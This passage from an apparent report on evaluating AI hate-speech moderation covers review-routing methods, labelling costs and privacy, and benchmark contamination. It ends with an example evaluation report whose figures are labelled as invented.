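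Other systems, such as *Venire*, predict disagreement directly and send contested comments to a panel. In *Venire*'s simulations on a large toxicity dataset, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset, built around a real Reddit rule, 60% of cases had to go to panels for a similar result. Villate-Castillo and colleagues combine predicted disagreement with conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels containing the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A set that contains both "toxic" and "not toxic" is a reason to ask a person. The chosen rate is guaranteed only while new posts resemble those used to set up the method, which is a problem when memes change quickly.

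In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) also record why a model is uncertain. Their models can flag a case because the evidence is inconclusive, such as an ambiguous video frame, or because the policy doesn't cover it. Cases with inconclusive evidence go to a senior reviewer, while gaps in the policy lead to a change in the guidelines or more training. This might have helped with the two-buttons meme, since part of the trouble was an unpublished rule on satire.

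Their cost figures suit a business better than the public. They estimated the cost of a mistake from the customers it would drive away, and put the cost of a review at 64% of that. At this ratio, review is worthwhile only if the model is more likely to be wrong than right. They also use one cost for both kinds of mistake, so wrongly removing a rebuttal counts the same as missing a threat.

Another signal is instability in a model's decisions. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) sends a post to review if the model chooses different actions for the post's English and mixed-language versions. For memes, a platform could compare decisions on a screenshot with and without the added comment. This would flag cases where the comment changes the decision, but not cases where the model ignores the comment completely.

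| Rule | Posts sent to people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | those where review is cheaper than acting or doing nothing | needs calibrated scores and agreed costs |
| Fixed capacity | those with the largest expected saving | posts gather views while they wait |
| Predicted disagreement | those that people would probably judge differently | may spend reviewers' time on posts that do little harm |
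| Stated reason for doubt | those where the model reports missing evidence or an unclear rule | misses cases where the model is wrong but sure |
| Instability | those where a change of form changes the action | misses consistent mistakes |

A platform could use expected cost for most posts and reserve some reviewers for likely disagreements. A test of this combination should include some posts that the system did not send to any reviewer. Otherwise, the test can't show which difficult cases the system missed.

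### Cost, privacy and access

The labelling is affordable for a large platform. Having three readers label each of the 34,950 posts would take about 105,000 judgements, which would cost about $70,000 at two minutes per judgement and $20 an hour. Repeating this every quarter in eight languages would cost about $2.2 million a year, compared with the roughly $400 million that Tonneau and colleagues' simulation implies for preventing most exposure to hate in eight languages. A small platform could label a quarter as many posts and accept margins of error twice as wide.

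Language models could make it cheaper still. Pinterest uses them for its daily labels and reports a 95% lower cost per label than with human review. But small labelling errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. If a model catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly labels just 0.1% of harmless ones, it will measure a prevalence of 0.36% where the truth is 0.29%, and more than a quarter of the posts it calls hateful will be harmless. Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction:

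true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the labelling model's recall and *f* is its false positive rate. People have to estimate both by checking part of the same sample. The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels, so it can't fix a false positive rate for satire if the labelling model also mislabels satire. People should label the rare types of harmless post themselves.

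Privacy is a more serious objection, because readers would see people's posts in context. Pinterest restricts access to the samples, limits how long it keeps them, and never uses the labels to act against a post or user. Tonneau and colleagues published tweet IDs with their labels but not the text, and reworded the examples they printed. An evaluator can follow the same practices and leave out private messages. It can also publish rates and counts without publishing anyone's post, though it may need to merge very small groups.

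Outside researchers mostly can't do this evaluation. Tonneau and colleagues relied on data access that Twitter offered at the time, and they warn that access to platform data keeps shrinking. A team that collects public posts can estimate prevalence, but it doesn't have the platform's scores or the posts the platform removed before the team could collect them. The platform could run the evaluation and let an independent auditor choose the day, check how the platform drew the sample, and relabel a random part of it. EU law already requires the largest platforms to report error rates for automated moderation in each language, and a common method would make those reports more useful.

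### Gaming, and what benchmarks are still for

Developers can include a published test such as HateCheck or Hateful Memes in a model's training data, deliberately or not, which raises the model's score without improving it much elsewhere. Fresh random samples are harder to train for because nobody knows in advance which posts they will contain. The platform must still hide the sample from the team that runs the classifier until the evaluation ends.

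A platform could also improve its numbers by narrowing its definition of hate, or by raising its threshold and publishing only precision. Fixing the wording of the definition in advance and reporting both error rates would make these changes visible. It wouldn't prevent them, and a narrower definition may sometimes be the right choice.

Benchmarks remain useful for comparing models. Every team can test its models on the same memes at little cost, without access to a platform's data, and a benchmark with many confounders tests an ability that random posts rarely call for. A team choosing between twenty models could use benchmarks to narrow them to three, then run those three on a sample of real posts without letting them remove any posts.

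### An example report

All figures below are invented and continue the sampling example of one million English-language posts with images from a single day. Posts that score above a fixed threshold are removed automatically. Three readers judged each of the 34,950 sampled posts, and nine more judged those on which the first three disagreed. The ranges are 95% margins of error, which are only rough for the smallest groups.

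| Measure (invented figures) | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hate | 0.29% | 0.27–0.31% |
| Hateful posts missed | 31% | 26–36% |
| Threats and calls for violence missed | 20% | 10–50% |
| Views of missed hateful posts in the first week | 360,000 | 150,000–700,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 0.20% | 0.19–0.21% |
| Precision of removals | 50% | 48–52% |
| Precision of removals by image matching (500 audited separately) | 97% | 95–98% |
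| Net benefit per million posts, if a miss is five times as bad | 1,600 | 1,530–1,670 |

The second table divides the harmless posts by type.

| Type of harmless post (invented figures) | Posts | Removed | False positive rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 22–38% |
| – about hate against Muslims | 330 | 120 | 36% | 20–52% |
| – about hate against women | 220 | 40 | 18% | 6–30% |
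| Reclaimed slurs | 400 | 160 | 40% | 27–53% |
| News reporting about hate | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 3–7% |
| Satire | 4,000 | 120 | 3% | 2–4% |
| All other harmless posts | 989,700 | 1,320 | 0.13% | 0.12–0.14% |

The system removes only one harmless post in 500, but it removes almost a third of the rebuttals. The difference between rebuttals about Muslims and about women could be chance, and another round or two of sampling would help show whether it is. The range for threats is also wide because of sampling. Readers found no missed threats in the lowest score band, but a single one there would have represented 40.

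At a cost ratio of five, this system is better than removing nothing. A platform that had promised to remove no more than one rebuttal in a hundred would still have to change the system, for example by having reviewers check posts that quote or reply to hate before it removes them. That would take reviewers' time and leave some hateful posts up for longer, and the next round of sampling would show how much longer.
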